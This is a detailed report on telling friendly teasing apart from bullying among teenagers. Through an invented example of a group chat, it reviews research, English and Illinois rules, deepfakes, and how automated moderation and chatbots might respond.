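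That difference matters, because a survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the mockery or the eating problem came first. If mockery were the main cause, we would expect the link to hold up well in the studies that followed people over time. Mockery might still cause eating problems, but the effect might fade or occur only in some adolescents. Day and colleagues note that few researchers had looked for factors that might explain or alter the link.

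It is reasonable to believe that bullying causes some of this harm, because the association appears in several countries, grows with longer exposure in the Danish data, and often remains after adjustment for earlier symptoms. A stricter system would reduce the harm only if it detected the bullying and somebody then stopped it or helped the target, and none of these studies tested an alert.

The research also provides little evidence about the effects of a single joke. Several of the studies measured victimization with one question, such as whether the person had been bullied at school, and the clearest results concern bullying that lasted. Missing Leo's first lawnmower joke would probably do Sam very little harm, but missing the eleventh, after Sam has asked him to stop, could do a good deal more.

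A counsellor deciding whether to speak to Sam doesn't need to know whether the jokes caused Sam's depression. Even if Sam was depressed before the jokes began, Sam needs help and the jokes are worth stopping.

### How a joke excuses cruelty

*But Miss, it was only banter*, from a British coalition called the Anti-Bullying Alliance, opens with how often people hear banter used as an excuse for unkindness. The excuse works partly because nobody can disprove it. If Leo writes that Sam looks ridiculous and Sam objects, Leo can say he didn't mean it, and Sam can't prove otherwise.

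By saying he was joking, Leo also shifts the blame from what he wrote to Sam's inability to take a joke. Sam has to choose between accepting the remark and looking humourless in front of the others. Anyone who laughed has a reason to take Leo's side, because admitting that the joke was cruel would mean admitting they had enjoyed it.

Adolescents who are told often enough that the bullying they experience is only teasing may come to believe it. A boy who hears every day that the jokes about his accent are just banter may decide that he has nothing to report, or that a teacher would tell him the same thing. He would then answer "no" if asked whether he was being bullied, even though he still dreaded going to school.

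Most teenagers who write "jk" are presumably joking. But in Kruger and colleagues' laboratory experiment, unkind teasers accepted the excuse that they were joking at least as readily as kind ones. A system should therefore treat the phrase as close to neutral. If "jk" lowered the estimated risk, bullies would learn to add it, and if it raised the estimate, the system would punish teenagers for trying to make themselves clear.

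### The British guidance on "banter"

The Department for Education's statutory guidance for England, *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Part 5* (2026), tells schools never to dismiss sexual harassment or sexual violence as "banter" or as a normal part of childhood. The stated reason is that doing so can normalise abuse, so that children accept it and don't come forward. The guidance came into force on 1 September 2026.

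*Updates to Keeping Children Safe in Education*, a law firm's summary (Etherington, 2026), describes the warning as a reminder not to dismiss "harmful conduct" between children as banter, while The Key's *Governors' role in preventing child-on-child abuse* ties it to sexual violence and harassment. The narrower reading fits the wording of Part 5, so the warning doesn't directly cover a joke about a haircut.

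Schools have a good reason not to extend zero tolerance of sexual harassment to teasing about things like hair. The Department for Education defines sexual harassment as unwanted conduct of a sexual nature, so once a school has established that something was sexual harassment, it already knows that the target didn't want it and that it wasn't friendly banter. But some friends enjoy teasing each other about their hair, and a school with zero tolerance of that would have to punish them or first find out whether the target minded.

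Other parts of the guidance are more relevant to ordinary ridicule. According to *Key changes introduced in Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) 2026* (2026), a summary of the new edition, the guidance now makes clear that verbal abuse can be a form of emotional abuse. It also puts more emphasis on recognising abuse between children early, and treats it as a safeguarding concern for every child involved, which would include the one responsible.

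The hard cases are those that seem too minor to refer to anyone. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) reports that people who commented on verbal abuse wanted clearer routes for concerns that might not meet existing thresholds for intervention. Some thought that the existing categories of emotional abuse and bullying already covered verbal abuse. Harmful teasing that falls short of bullying often doesn't meet those thresholds, so a teacher may be sure that a pupil is miserable but not know how to report it.

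### What a lenient system would miss

How much bullying a tolerant system misses depends on how it recognises banter. In the invented batch of 10,000 messages, the classifier caught 90 of the 100 bullying messages and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose the developer adds a rule that clears any message with a laughing or skull emoji, and that these emoji appear in 60% of the false alarms and half of the bullying messages caught.

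| Invented result | Without the emoji rule | With the emoji rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying messages caught | 90 | 45 |
| Bullying messages missed | 10 | 55 |
| False alarms | 495 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 19% |

The rule removes almost 300 false alarms, which benefits the teenagers who sent those messages. But the system now misses more than half of the bullying, and four in five of its flags are still wrong. A rule based on better evidence, such as whether the target has ever asked for the jokes to stop, might spare as much banter and miss fewer serious cases.

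A defender of the lenient system could answer that bullying usually involves many messages, and the system has to catch only one. If it had a 55% chance of missing each message, independently of the others, it would miss every message in an eleven-message campaign only about once in 700 times.

A system's errors on messages from the same bully are unlikely to be independent. A bully who ends one message with a skull emoji probably ends most of them that way, so a rule that clears the first message as a joke will clear the others for the same reason. The campaigns that such a system misses entirely are the ones in which the bully always sounds playful. Measuring only the share of messages caught wouldn't reveal this, so a developer would also need to count the campaigns in which the system caught nothing.

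The developer would also hear mostly about false alarms. When a system wrongly warns Leo, he knows about it and can complain. When it overlooks jokes that Sam hates, Sam isn't told and may not even know that the system exists. A company that adjusts its settings in response to complaints will therefore keep making the system more lenient. The Department for Education similarly tells schools that an absence of reports doesn't mean that sexual harassment isn't happening.

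### Fabricated images, voices and videos

Generative AI gives teenagers more ways to make fun of each other because it can produce images, sound and video on request. Some are harmless. If Leo makes a video of Sam riding a lawnmower across the moon, nobody will think it is real, and Sam may be the first to share it. The absurdity is a playfulness marker, like the exaggeration in the original joke.

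A realistic fake lacks that sign that it is a joke. Suppose Leo instead makes a convincing video of Sam crying in the school toilets about the haircut. A classmate who sees it may believe it. Sam can deny it, but a denial spreads the story further and may not persuade anyone. A fake voice note in which Sam's cloned voice insults a friend could do more damage, because the friend might stop speaking to Sam without saying why.

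The new tools also make fakes easier to produce. A teenager once needed some skill to make a believable one, and the effort gave time for second thoughts. A classifier that reads only text would miss the fake itself. If the chat contains a video file and six replies of "💀💀💀", the classifier could detect the laughter but not what the video shows.

Surveys suggest that schools now deal with manipulated images regularly, but they provide little information about non-sexual ridicule. Lucas (2026) reported in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* that two in five headteachers surveyed had experienced pupils' images being misused, manipulated or used in a blackmail attempt. These cases could include both a fake video of somebody crying and a stranger's attempt at extortion. Fewer than half of the heads said their process for obtaining consent to use pupils' images addressed the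 threat of deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI).

In the United States, the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 1,030 high-school students in summer 2025. Tech Times UK's *Illinois School AI Image Incident Highlights New Cyberbullying Protections* (2026) reports that 36% had heard in the previous school year about deepfakes of someone connected with their school, down from 40% the year before. Among parents, the share rose from 17% to 27%. Students were therefore more likely than parents to know about such deepfakes, but the figures don't show how many people were targeted, because hundreds of students can hear about the same one.

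Teachers may not be much better prepared than parents. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (2026) reported in November that many educators don't know much about the risk of deepfakes, according to new data from the Education Week Research Center. A teacher who doesn't know how easily a pupil can fake a voice might discipline Sam for the insulting voice note. The adult who was supposed to correct the system's miss would then have made things worse.

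### What official rules require someone to establish

Tech Times UK reports that since 1 July 2026, Illinois's legal definition of cyberbullying has included electronically sharing an unauthorised "digital replica" of someone when this has certain harmful effects, such as harming a student's mental health or substantially interfering with their education.

To count as a digital replica, a fake must be realistic and appear in a sound recording or an audiovisual work such as a video. The fake voice note and the fake video of Sam would probably qualify, but the lawnmower on the moon probably wouldn't because it isn't realistic. It is unclear whether a single altered photograph counts. The state's older cyberbullying rules may cover one that does harm, so the same humiliating image could fall under different rules as a photograph than as a video.

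The table compares these tests with the CDC's definition of bullying, which is meant for collecting statistics and has no legal force.

| Standard | What someone has to establish | What a chat log could show | What it would probably leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: sexual harassment between children | The conduct was sexual and unwanted | The words, and any objection | Whether a target who laughed wanted it |
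| Illinois: digital replicas | Someone shared a realistic replica without authorisation, with a harmful consequence that the law specifies | The file, and who shared it | Whether the person had agreed, and what harm followed |
| Illinois: off-campus bullying that involves technology | It substantially disrupted education or the running of the school | The messages | The disruption |
| CDC: bullying | Unwanted aggression, a power imbalance, and repetition or a high likelihood of it | The number and dates of the messages | Whether the target felt less powerful |

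Each standard depends partly on something outside the chat. The Illinois tests also depend on a message's consequences, which nobody can know at the time it is sent. A moderation system that has to decide in a fraction of a second whether to deliver Leo's video can only estimate whether it is likely to harm Sam's mental health, because Sam hasn't seen it yet.

People investigating afterwards have more time than a model does. Illinois schools must make diligent efforts to tell parents within 24 hours of learning that a student is involved in alleged bullying, and all reasonable efforts to finish investigating within 10 school days. During the investigation, staff can ask Sam how the video felt, ask Leo whether Sam had agreed to it, and check whether Sam has been missing lessons. If a developer copied the legal test into a model's instructions without providing the findings of an investigation,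 the model would have to guess whether most parts of the test were met.

A legal threshold is also a poor guide to when a system should first alert someone. It has to be fairly demanding because it determines when a school must act or when somebody has broken a rule. If software alerted people only after substantial interference with a student's education, the alert would come after harm that an earlier conversation might have prevented.

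### Would somebody else notice?

Targets of bullying can also get help without the software. They could tell a parent, a friend could tell a teacher, or a teacher could notice the bullying. If most targets get help in one of these ways, a lenient system does less harm than one would expect from the number of cases it misses.

When the system misses bullying, an adult may still learn of it from the target. How often this happens depends on how many targets tell an adult and whether the system would have caught those same cases anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 bullied teenagers tell an adult and the system detects the bullying in 70 of the 100 cases. The number of cases missed by both routes could then be anywhere from 0, if all 30 teenagers the system misses tell an adult, to 30, if none of them do.

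| Invented case | Detected among the 40 who tell | Detected among the 60 who don't | Neither told nor detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection has nothing to do with telling | 28 | 42 | 18 |
| The system does better with those who tell | 38 | 32 | 28 |

The system is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it leaves ten more teenagers without help from either source. The second row is more realistic. A girl who writes "stop, this isn't funny" in the chat gives the system clear evidence, and she may also be more willing to speak to a teacher. A boy who types "lol" and tells nobody is hard for both the system and a teacher to find. If only 20 of the 100 told an adult, the system would matter even more, because the other 80 would depend on someone or something else noticing.

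The Department for Education's advice on sexual harassment and violence says that children may struggle to tell anyone what has happened and may instead show distress through their behaviour, hoping that an adult will notice. Some face extra barriers because of disability, sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The advice therefore says staff should act on a concern without waiting for the child to tell them. It covers more serious abuse than teasing, and victims of such abuse could be more ashamed and less willing to speak. But the fear of being told it was only a joke gives a teenager who has been mocked a reason to keep quiet that a victim of violence may not have.

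The same advice supports the reply. Adults may learn of abuse from a friend or an overheard conversation, so a target who says nothing still has some chance of help. In Sam's group chat, two other people have read every joke. A friend's report would also include information the software lacks, such as whether Sam stopped coming to lunch after the haircut.

Whether telling an adult helps depends on what the adult does next. The Department for Education warns that a poor first response may discourage a child from saying more. If a student tells a teacher about jokes at their expense and the teacher says to ignore them, a survey would count that as a disclosure, but the student is no better off and may not tell an adult again.

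A school could estimate how many cases of bullying both the software and staff miss by comparing an anonymous survey of pupils with the number of pupils named in alerts and staff reports. The estimate would be rough, because some bullied pupils have come to believe that it was banter and will say that nobody has bullied them. Asking pupils whether anyone keeps making jokes that they wish would stop might count more of them.

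## Choosing a response when the system is unsure

A system that acts on weak evidence will interrupt friends who are teasing each other, but one that waits for strong evidence will leave some bullied teenagers without help. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the system several responses, from mild to severe. Asking a teenager to reread his joke does little harm if he and the other person are friends, so the system can do that on weak evidence, but it should have much stronger evidence before reporting him to his school.

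### When an action is worth its cost

A short calculation shows how much evidence each response needs. Let p be the probability that a message is part of bullying, given everything the system can read. Let H be the harm the bullying will do if nobody intervenes, and e the share of that harm a particular action would prevent. Let C be the harm the action would do if there were no bullying.

If the system acts, it has a probability p of preventing harm worth eH, and a probability 1 − p of causing the cost C for nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, when

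peH > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + eH) > C, so the system should act when

p > C ÷ (C + eH).

The values in the table are invented, with H set at 100.

| Response | Cost if wrong (C) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Worth taking when p is above | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompt to the sender | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Hiding the message | 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
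| Report to the school | 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Above 0.67 |

A report prevents five times as much harm as a prompt, but a mistaken report does 50 times as much harm as a mistaken prompt, so reporting needs stronger evidence. The last two columns differ because an action can be better than doing nothing without being the best choice. At p = 0.52, a report does slightly more good than harm (0.52 × 50 − 0.48 × 50 = 2), but hiding the message does better (0.52 × 30 − 0.48 × 10 = 10.8).

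In the invented batch of 10,000 messages, the classifier raised 585 flags, of which only 90 were correct. Using the same values, sending a prompt for every flag would prevent 900 units of harm (90 × 10) and cause 495. Reporting every flag to a school would prevent 4,500 units and cause 24,750. A classifier whose flags are usually wrong can therefore be accurate enough for prompts but far too inaccurate for reports.

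### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every message that isn't bullying as harmless. It would count a prompt that stopped the girl from joking about her friend's stammer as a mistake, because the joke wasn't bullying. A developer could correct this by estimating the probability that the target is hurt, with a lower value of H for a single thoughtless joke than for a campaign.

The rule also needs a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If only 15% of the messages that score 0.6 are bullying, a system that treats the score as a probability will hide messages when it should only send prompts.

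Ten needless prompts may annoy a group of friends more than ten times as much as one, and the friends may stop reading them. Suppose that after a few weeks the burden of a needless prompt has risen from 1 to 3 and the share of harm a prompt prevents has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. The threshold for prompting then rises from 0.09 to 0.38. A system that judged each message separately would miss this change, so the safeguard needs to track how often it has interrupted the same people.

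People will also disagree about how much harm a mistaken report does. A head teacher who thinks it leads only to an awkward conversation might set C at 10, which lowers the threshold for a report to 0.17. A boy who fears that an investigation would reveal to his parents that he is gay might set C at 500, which raises the threshold to 0.91. Both would be using the formula correctly. Leo also bears most of the harm of a mistaken report, while Sam gets most of the benefit of a correct one, so adding the two together assumes that a gain for Sam can make up for a loss to Leo.

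Finally, an action can backfire. If Leo's friends blame Sam for a report and become crueller, e is negative, and the report isn't worth making however sure the system is. The formula is therefore most useful for getting developers to state these assumptions. The evidence on each response gives some idea of what the values might be.

### Asking the sender to reconsider

The largest test of prompts took place on Twitter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) studied 219,052 users who were about to send a reply that an algorithm considered offensive. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a prompt that displayed the draft and let them send, edit or delete it. Over six weeks, prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the other group, a reduction of 6.4%. Both groups sent about the same number of replies in total, so the prompts don't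 seem to have discouraged users from talking.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 to be less offensive than the original, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. Some users had only put asterisks in a swear word. Roughly one prompt in six therefore led to a milder reply or to none.

Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw a prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day, which limited both repetition and annoyance. Prompted users were less likely to write further offensive replies, and Katsaros and colleagues suggest that some may have started to reconsider before they wrote anything.

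All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and they do not report users' ages. A bigger limitation for teasing is that the trial mostly covered clear cases. Five annotators read each of 1,929 flagged replies from before the trial, and most of the five judged the reply toxic in 95% of cases. The trial therefore shows little about how people react when a system flags a joke between friends, even though Twitter had begun to take users' past interactions into account.

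In *Thinking before posting?* (2017), Van Royen, Poels and colleagues asked 321 adolescents aged 15 to 16 how likely they were to harass someone on a social network, before and after they saw one of three messages encouraging them to reconsider. Their intention to harass fell with all three messages, but it also fell after a delay with no message.

The finding about the delay is useful when a system is unsure, because the system can delay a message without accusing anyone. Leo might resent a warning that his joke looks like bullying, but he might hardly notice if the chat took a few seconds to send it. However, the experiment measured what adolescents said they would do, and some may have given a more respectable answer only because the researchers had asked twice.

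A pause helps someone who is about to write something in anger. Leo isn't angry. He needs information about Sam, because rereading the lawnmower joke won't show him that Sam dislikes it.

Many senders may be in Leo's position. Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that people whose posts another user had reported said 90% of the time that they had not meant to upset anyone (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). Some were presumably excusing themselves, as the unkind teasers in Kruger and colleagues' experiment did.

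Young people attribute cyberbullying to both ignorance and malice. *Findings from the consultation with children on cyberbullying* (Janta, Webb and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Union survey of 6,343 children aged 12 to 17, who could choose several reasons why people cyberbully. About 70% chose "for fun and attention", and 35% thought the people responsible don't understand that it's hurtful. The sample was not representative, since 40% of the children came from Romania. If the children are right, feedback about the target's feelings would help with some senders but do little to stop others.

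Bejar proposed using senders' reactions to distinguish those who would behave differently if they knew the effect from those who would not. Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) include a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, which recommends starting with "nudges" that assume the sender meant well. The company can then take firmer action against senders who don't change their behavior. This resembles Patchin's test for intent. A prompt can therefore provide evidence as well as prevent harm, if it tells the sender something about the target and not just that the wording looks rude.

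### Asking the target privately

A target can know things that an outsider can't see. Shareable's *Can Science Make Facebook More Compassionate*, a republished article from 2012, describes how Bejar and his colleagues at Facebook reviewed photos that users had flagged as inappropriate. Most looked harmless, with people hugging, smiling or pulling faces. But the team noticed that in the vast majority of cases, the person who had flagged the photo was in it, and a Facebook friend had posted it.

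The pattern held for serious complaints from teenagers. Bejar testified that in half of the cases they flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to Facebook's staff. Better detection of offensive content would not have found those cases, because nothing in them was visibly offensive.

A system that suspects a problem could therefore ask the target. Suppose it sends a private question to the targets in 100 chats like Sam's, and 30 of them are being bullied. If 18 of those 30 say they want the jokes to stop, along with 7 of the other 70, the probability of bullying is 72% among the 25 who want the jokes to stop and 16% among the 75 who say they are fine or don't answer.

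The question is useful because the answer can change what the system should do next. At the invented values above, a 30% chance of bullying justifies a prompt to the sender, a 72% chance would justify a report, and a 16% chance still justifies a prompt. "I'm fine" shouldn't close the case, because 12 of the 75 teenagers who give that answer are being bullied.

Asking Sam can also cause problems. Sam may have forgotten the joke, and a message from the platform could make it seem more serious than it was. If Leo sees the question over Sam's shoulder, he may accuse Sam of complaining. The message should therefore be easy to ignore and should not call Sam a victim.

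Researchers in Ireland interviewed 15 people aged 12 to 17 and held focus groups with another 44 to explore how young people might react to such messages. They showed participants mock-ups of AI systems that respond to cyberbullying. In one, a girl received mean comments on a TikTok video, and the app notified her that it might have detected cyberbullying. It kept the comments hidden unless she chose to read them.

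Most of the 59 participants welcomed some automatic scanning for cyberbullying, but became less sure when the researchers asked about privacy. They wanted to be able to switch it off, and were especially wary of scanning in private messages. One 16-year-old boy found the idea "very scary" and said he would think twice about what he wrote. Girls aged 16 to 17 worried that the AI would mistake friends' jokes about each other's weight for bullying. The mock-ups were hypothetical, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funded the research. Still, the participants' reactions suggest that a platform should let teenagers decide in advance whether they want such questions.

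### Tools the target controls

Sam could also start the process. In 2011, Facebook began to redesign its reporting tools with help from university psychologists, including the teasing researcher Dacher Keltner and Marc Brackett of Yale. Facebook's *Compassion Research Day* (2011) lists both as speakers at an event on the subject.

Keltner's team at Berkeley worked on messages that Facebook users could send to someone who had posted a photo the user disliked. Shareable reports that only 20% of users sent a message when they had to write it themselves. When Facebook supplied a blunt message asking the poster to remove the photo, 51% sent it. The Berkeley team's version used the poster's name, asked politely and gave a reason, for instance that the photo was "a little embarrassing to me". Between 75% and 80% of users sent this version unedited. Half of the people who received it deleted the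 photo, compared with a third under the old system.

Later figures were similar. Pacific Standard's *Friends With Benefits* reports that 85% of recipients removed the photo or replied, and that 65% felt positive about the person who had contacted them. These results concern photos and users in general, so they may not apply to jokes between 14-year-olds. But they suggest that many people will respond well to a polite objection if somebody helps the target make it.

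Brackett's team designed a version for teenagers, starting with those aged 13 and 14. In focus groups and interviews, they learned that some teenagers thought clicking "Report" would bring the police, and that many did not consider what had happened to them "harassment". The new version replaced "Report" with "This post is a problem". It let teenagers say that someone had been mean to them, threatened them or posted something they just didn't like, and asked how they felt. It then offered messages they could send to the other person or to a trusted adult.

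When teenagers used the new system for their own problems, 53% of these were posts they "didn't like" and only 3% were threats, according to Shareable. About 43% contacted a trusted adult, compared with 19% under the old system. Yale University's *Yale Researchers Member of Scientific Team Collaborating with Facebook Engineers* (2013) reports that the researchers went on to study hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

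Bejar testified that only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions at the start of this work, while 82% completed a longer set by the end. The later version covered a wider variety of problems, so different teenagers may have been using it, and those who finished the questions did not necessarily get help. Even so, a rise of that size is hard to explain unless the new questions suited teenagers better. When Bejar returned to the company in 2019, the tools were gone, and Instagram's safety staff did not know about them.

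Meta still relies on the target's judgement in some cases. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that bullying is "highly personal by nature", which makes it harder to detect automatically. Meta's current *Bullying and harassment* rules ban some content whether or not the target complains, including derogatory sexualised drawings and, when the target is under 18, swearing at them. Other content breaks the rules only if the target reports it, including unwanted manipulated images, comparisons of someone's looks with another person's, and even neutral or positive descriptions of someone's body.

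The convincing fake video of Sam crying would probably fall into the second group, so Meta would wait for Sam or an authorised representative to report it. Waiting would be right if Sam had made the video with Leo as a joke, because nobody outside the friendship could tell it was a joke. The lawnmower joke is harder to place because Meta bans "statements of inferiority about physical appearance" without requiring a report from the target, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a joke about a bad haircut counts.

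A report from the target is strong evidence, but many targets never make one. In the 2021 email, Bejar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. Only 1% of those users reported it, and only 2% of those who reported it got the content removed, which is 2 removals for every 10,000 users with a bad experience. A company that assumed users didn't mind what they didn't report would therefore overlook most of what they disliked. The figures cover users of all ages and many kinds of bad experience, so the rates for bullied teenagers could differ.

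Some teenagers would rather deal with the problem themselves. In the Irish study, older girls in particular preferred tools that let a target get some distance without drawing attention, such as muting someone or removing a tag. In one mock-up, three girls left a fourth out of an event and then tagged her in the photos. The app offered to let a friend ask for the photos to be taken down. Girls aged 16 to 17 thought this was an overreaction, and one said, "Just untag her!"

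That preference is a good reason to make quiet tools easy to find, though it doesn't prove those tools are enough. The girls may have been right that involving a friend would prolong the quarrel. They may also have been embarrassed to admit in front of classmates that they would want help. Participants in individual interviews were more willing than those in focus groups to say they would rely on a friend the app could contact. The researchers warned that such attitudes could let platforms shift their responsibility for cyberbullying onto young users.

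### Prompting bystanders

A system could suggest that one of the two other members of Sam's group chat step in. Two studies from 2026 examined how AI might help bystanders, but both had adult participants.

In *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested EmojiGen, a tool that helps bystanders reply. The bystander picks an emoji, such as a hug or an angry face, and a language model drafts a reply that fits the emoji and the conversation. The researchers recruited 90 people with an average age of 27, none of whom usually spoke up against online bullying. Half had access to the tool while they browsed nine posts on a simulated social network, each with one cruel comment among friendlier ones.

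Participants with the tool wrote an average of 4.9 supportive comments to the people under attack, compared with 2.1 for those without it. Participants with the tool also challenged the bullies more often, felt more confident and found the task less stressful. When they used the tool to reply to a post, they published 70% of its drafts unchanged.

The study did not measure how targets felt, and they might value a clumsy message from a friend more than a fluent one from a machine. The cruel comments in the study were also unmistakable. One told a woman who had asked for fashion advice that she was too fat to talk about beauty. In Sam's chat, the same tool could help a friend scold Leo for a joke that Sam enjoyed.

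Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, studied why bystanders stay silent by watching 34 people aged 18 to 34 use a simulated social network in which language models played bullies, victims and onlookers. The first six participants scrolled past the bullying, though they could recognise it later when the researchers asked them to slow down. The researchers then removed the other posts and highlighted the bullying in red. All eight people who used that version noticed the bullying, but only one commented publicly.

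Many who stayed silent were thinking about themselves, for instance that they weren't the type to speak up. Others saw the incident as a private quarrel and contacted only the bully or the victim. Participants tended to comment publicly once they realised other people were watching and might take silence as approval. The study had no control group, and the final version included a checklist that suggested a public comment, so it can't show how much the practice itself helped.

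In one scenario close to teasing, a student character posted an embarrassing photo of a friend as a joke, without realising the harm. He removed the photo only if the participant explained the problem and accepted that he had meant well. If the participant accused him of bullying, he posted another. The researchers wrote these reactions based on earlier studies, so the scenario illustrates a sensible approach to someone like Leo but doesn't prove that it works.

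The effects in both studies may be smaller among 14-year-olds, who have to see the bully at school the next day. In a study of adolescents by DeSmet, Bastiaensens and colleagues, a computer game about cyberbullying made players more confident and more willing to help, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour or on the amount of bullying.

The Irish participants showed little support for prompting bystanders. Girls aged 13 to 14 thought a quarrel was none of a stranger's business, and some participants feared strangers would side with the bully for fun. A prompt also reveals to another person that the system has flagged Sam as being bullied, which Sam may want to keep private. It would be better to ask Sam first whether a friend could help, and to let Sam choose the friend.

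### Hiding a message

Unlike a prompt, hiding Leo's message takes the decision away from him. None of these studies tested whether hiding ambiguous jokes makes teenagers safer. The practical arguments for and against hiding a message depend mostly on who can still see it and how quickly it would spread.

If the system hid the lawnmower joke only from Sam, the other two members could laugh at it while Sam wondered what was going on. If it hid the joke from everyone, it would spare Sam the embarrassment but also prevent Sam from answering back. The system could also cover the message and let each person choose whether to read it, though a cover may make everyone curious.

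A sender also learns very little from having a message removed. In the email to Zuckerberg, Bejar described how someone had told his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen" after she posted about cars. She could delete the comment or block its author, who still wouldn't learn what was wrong with it. So a system that hides Leo's joke should explain why, preferably by citing Sam's request rather than a forbidden word.

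The case for hiding a post is much stronger when waiting would make the harm hard to undo. Once pupils have copied a fake video of Sam crying, removing the original does little good. If hiding the video before anyone sees it would prevent 80% of the harm instead of 30%, the threshold for hiding it falls from 0.25 to 0.11. A platform could hold the video for an hour and ask Sam about it privately. If Sam had agreed to the video, Leo's post would be delayed by only an hour.

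### Telling an adult

In the EU consultation, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent or carer about cyberbullying, while 11% said they wouldn't tell anyone. Older children were more likely to turn to friends and less likely to turn to parents or teachers. These answers describe what children expect to do, and a teenager who is actually being mocked may find it harder to tell someone.

Janta and colleagues asked children what would make cyberbullying easier to report. The most common answer, given by 45%, was knowing that something would be done. Several Irish participants doubted that their schools would do anything useful. One girl expected teachers to make the bully apologise "and leave it at that". Participants thought of the school mainly as a place that punishes bullies, and rarely as one that could help the target.

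It also matters who the adult is. The teenagers who used Facebook's redesigned tools chose whom to contact and could see the message before they sent it. With a school monitor, pupils don't choose who gets the alert, and it may go to an adult they fear. Offering to help Sam write to an aunt or a favourite teacher is therefore a much milder step than sending an automatic report, although both involve telling an adult.

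An automatic report is easier to justify when the possible harm is much greater. If a message suggested that someone might be about to attempt suicide, a developer might set H at 1,000 instead of 100. With the other values unchanged, the threshold for a report would fall from 0.50 to 0.09. It would then be reasonable to alert a trained adult even though most alerts would be mistaken. The lower threshold applies only to that kind of danger and does not justify reporting rude jokes on equally weak evidence.

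### From the first haircut joke to the eleventh

Suppose first that the system on Sam's messaging service has only the lawnmower joke and the "lol", and estimates the probability of bullying at 5%. This is below the threshold for a prompt, so the system should let the joke through. Sam can still mute Leo or tap something like "This post is a problem", which would be grounds for checking the exchange again.

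Now suppose Sam and the other members have all agreed to let the system use the past month of the chat. It finds the ten earlier jokes and the message "can we drop the hair thing", and raises its estimate to 30%. With the invented values, a prompt is now the best of the three responses in the table. Before delivering the eleventh joke, the app could remind Leo that Sam asked nine days ago to drop the subject, and ask whether he still wants to send it. Leo could already read that request in the chat, so the reminder reveals nothing Sam said in confidence.

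If Leo deletes the joke, the system doesn't need to do anything more. If he sends it anyway, he has ignored both the request and a reminder of it. The system could then privately ask Sam whether the jokes are still funny.

Suppose Sam answers that they aren't, and the estimate rises to 72%. The formula now supports reporting to the school. But it treats Sam's wishes as part of the harm of a mistake, and Sam can now state them directly. The app could offer to mute Leo, help Sam write to him, or help Sam tell an adult. It should let Sam choose unless someone seems to be in danger.

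Sam might pick a short message, such as "Leo, the hair jokes are getting to me, please stop". If Leo stops, Sam has solved the problem without a teacher, which is what many of the older Irish girls would have wanted. If Leo carries on, Sam can show an adult a clear record of having asked him to stop.

Sam might instead reply "it's fine" and not mean it. The system shouldn't repeat the question every evening, because Sam would soon learn to dismiss it. It could leave the question in the chat's settings, where only Sam can see it, so that Sam can change the answer later.

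## Requests to chatbots about teasing a classmate

Leo might ask a chatbot for a funnier line about the haircut before he writes anything in the group chat. Afterwards he might ask whether the joke was all right, and Sam might ask another chatbot whether it was bullying.

Adolescents probably often ask chatbots about teasing classmates. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the US charity Common Sense Media, cites a 2026 survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. *Is Google Gemini safe for under 13s?*, from Qustodio, which sells parental-control software, reports that almost one in five teenagers had used generative AI to make something as a joke or to tease someone. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets minded.

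Unlike a moderator, a chatbot gets only one side of the story, but it can ask questions, and users may be franker with it than with each other. A teenager is unlikely to tell a group chat that he wants to make a classmate cry, but he might say so when asking a chatbot for a joke. The company's responsibility is also different, because a chatbot may write the cruel joke itself, while a moderation system can only let through a joke that a user wrote.

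### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the addition of Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. These commit ChatGPT to put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised roleplay, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

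The announcement does not mention bullying, teasing or humour. It is only a summary, and the rest of the Model Spec also applies to teenagers, so the omission doesn't mean that ChatGPT may help with cruelty. But the announcement gives little guidance on how ChatGPT should respond when a 14-year-old asks for a roast (a string of joking insults) of a friend.

Later documents have the same gap. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies that other companies can use to classify risky content. The policies cover six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A joke about a classmate's weight might come under body ideals, but a joke about a stammer fits none of these areas. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers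 to add to them.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version that switches on automatically when a user seems to be under 18. Under the updated rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A chatbot that answered Sam's question by presenting itself as the one friend who understands Sam would break these rules.

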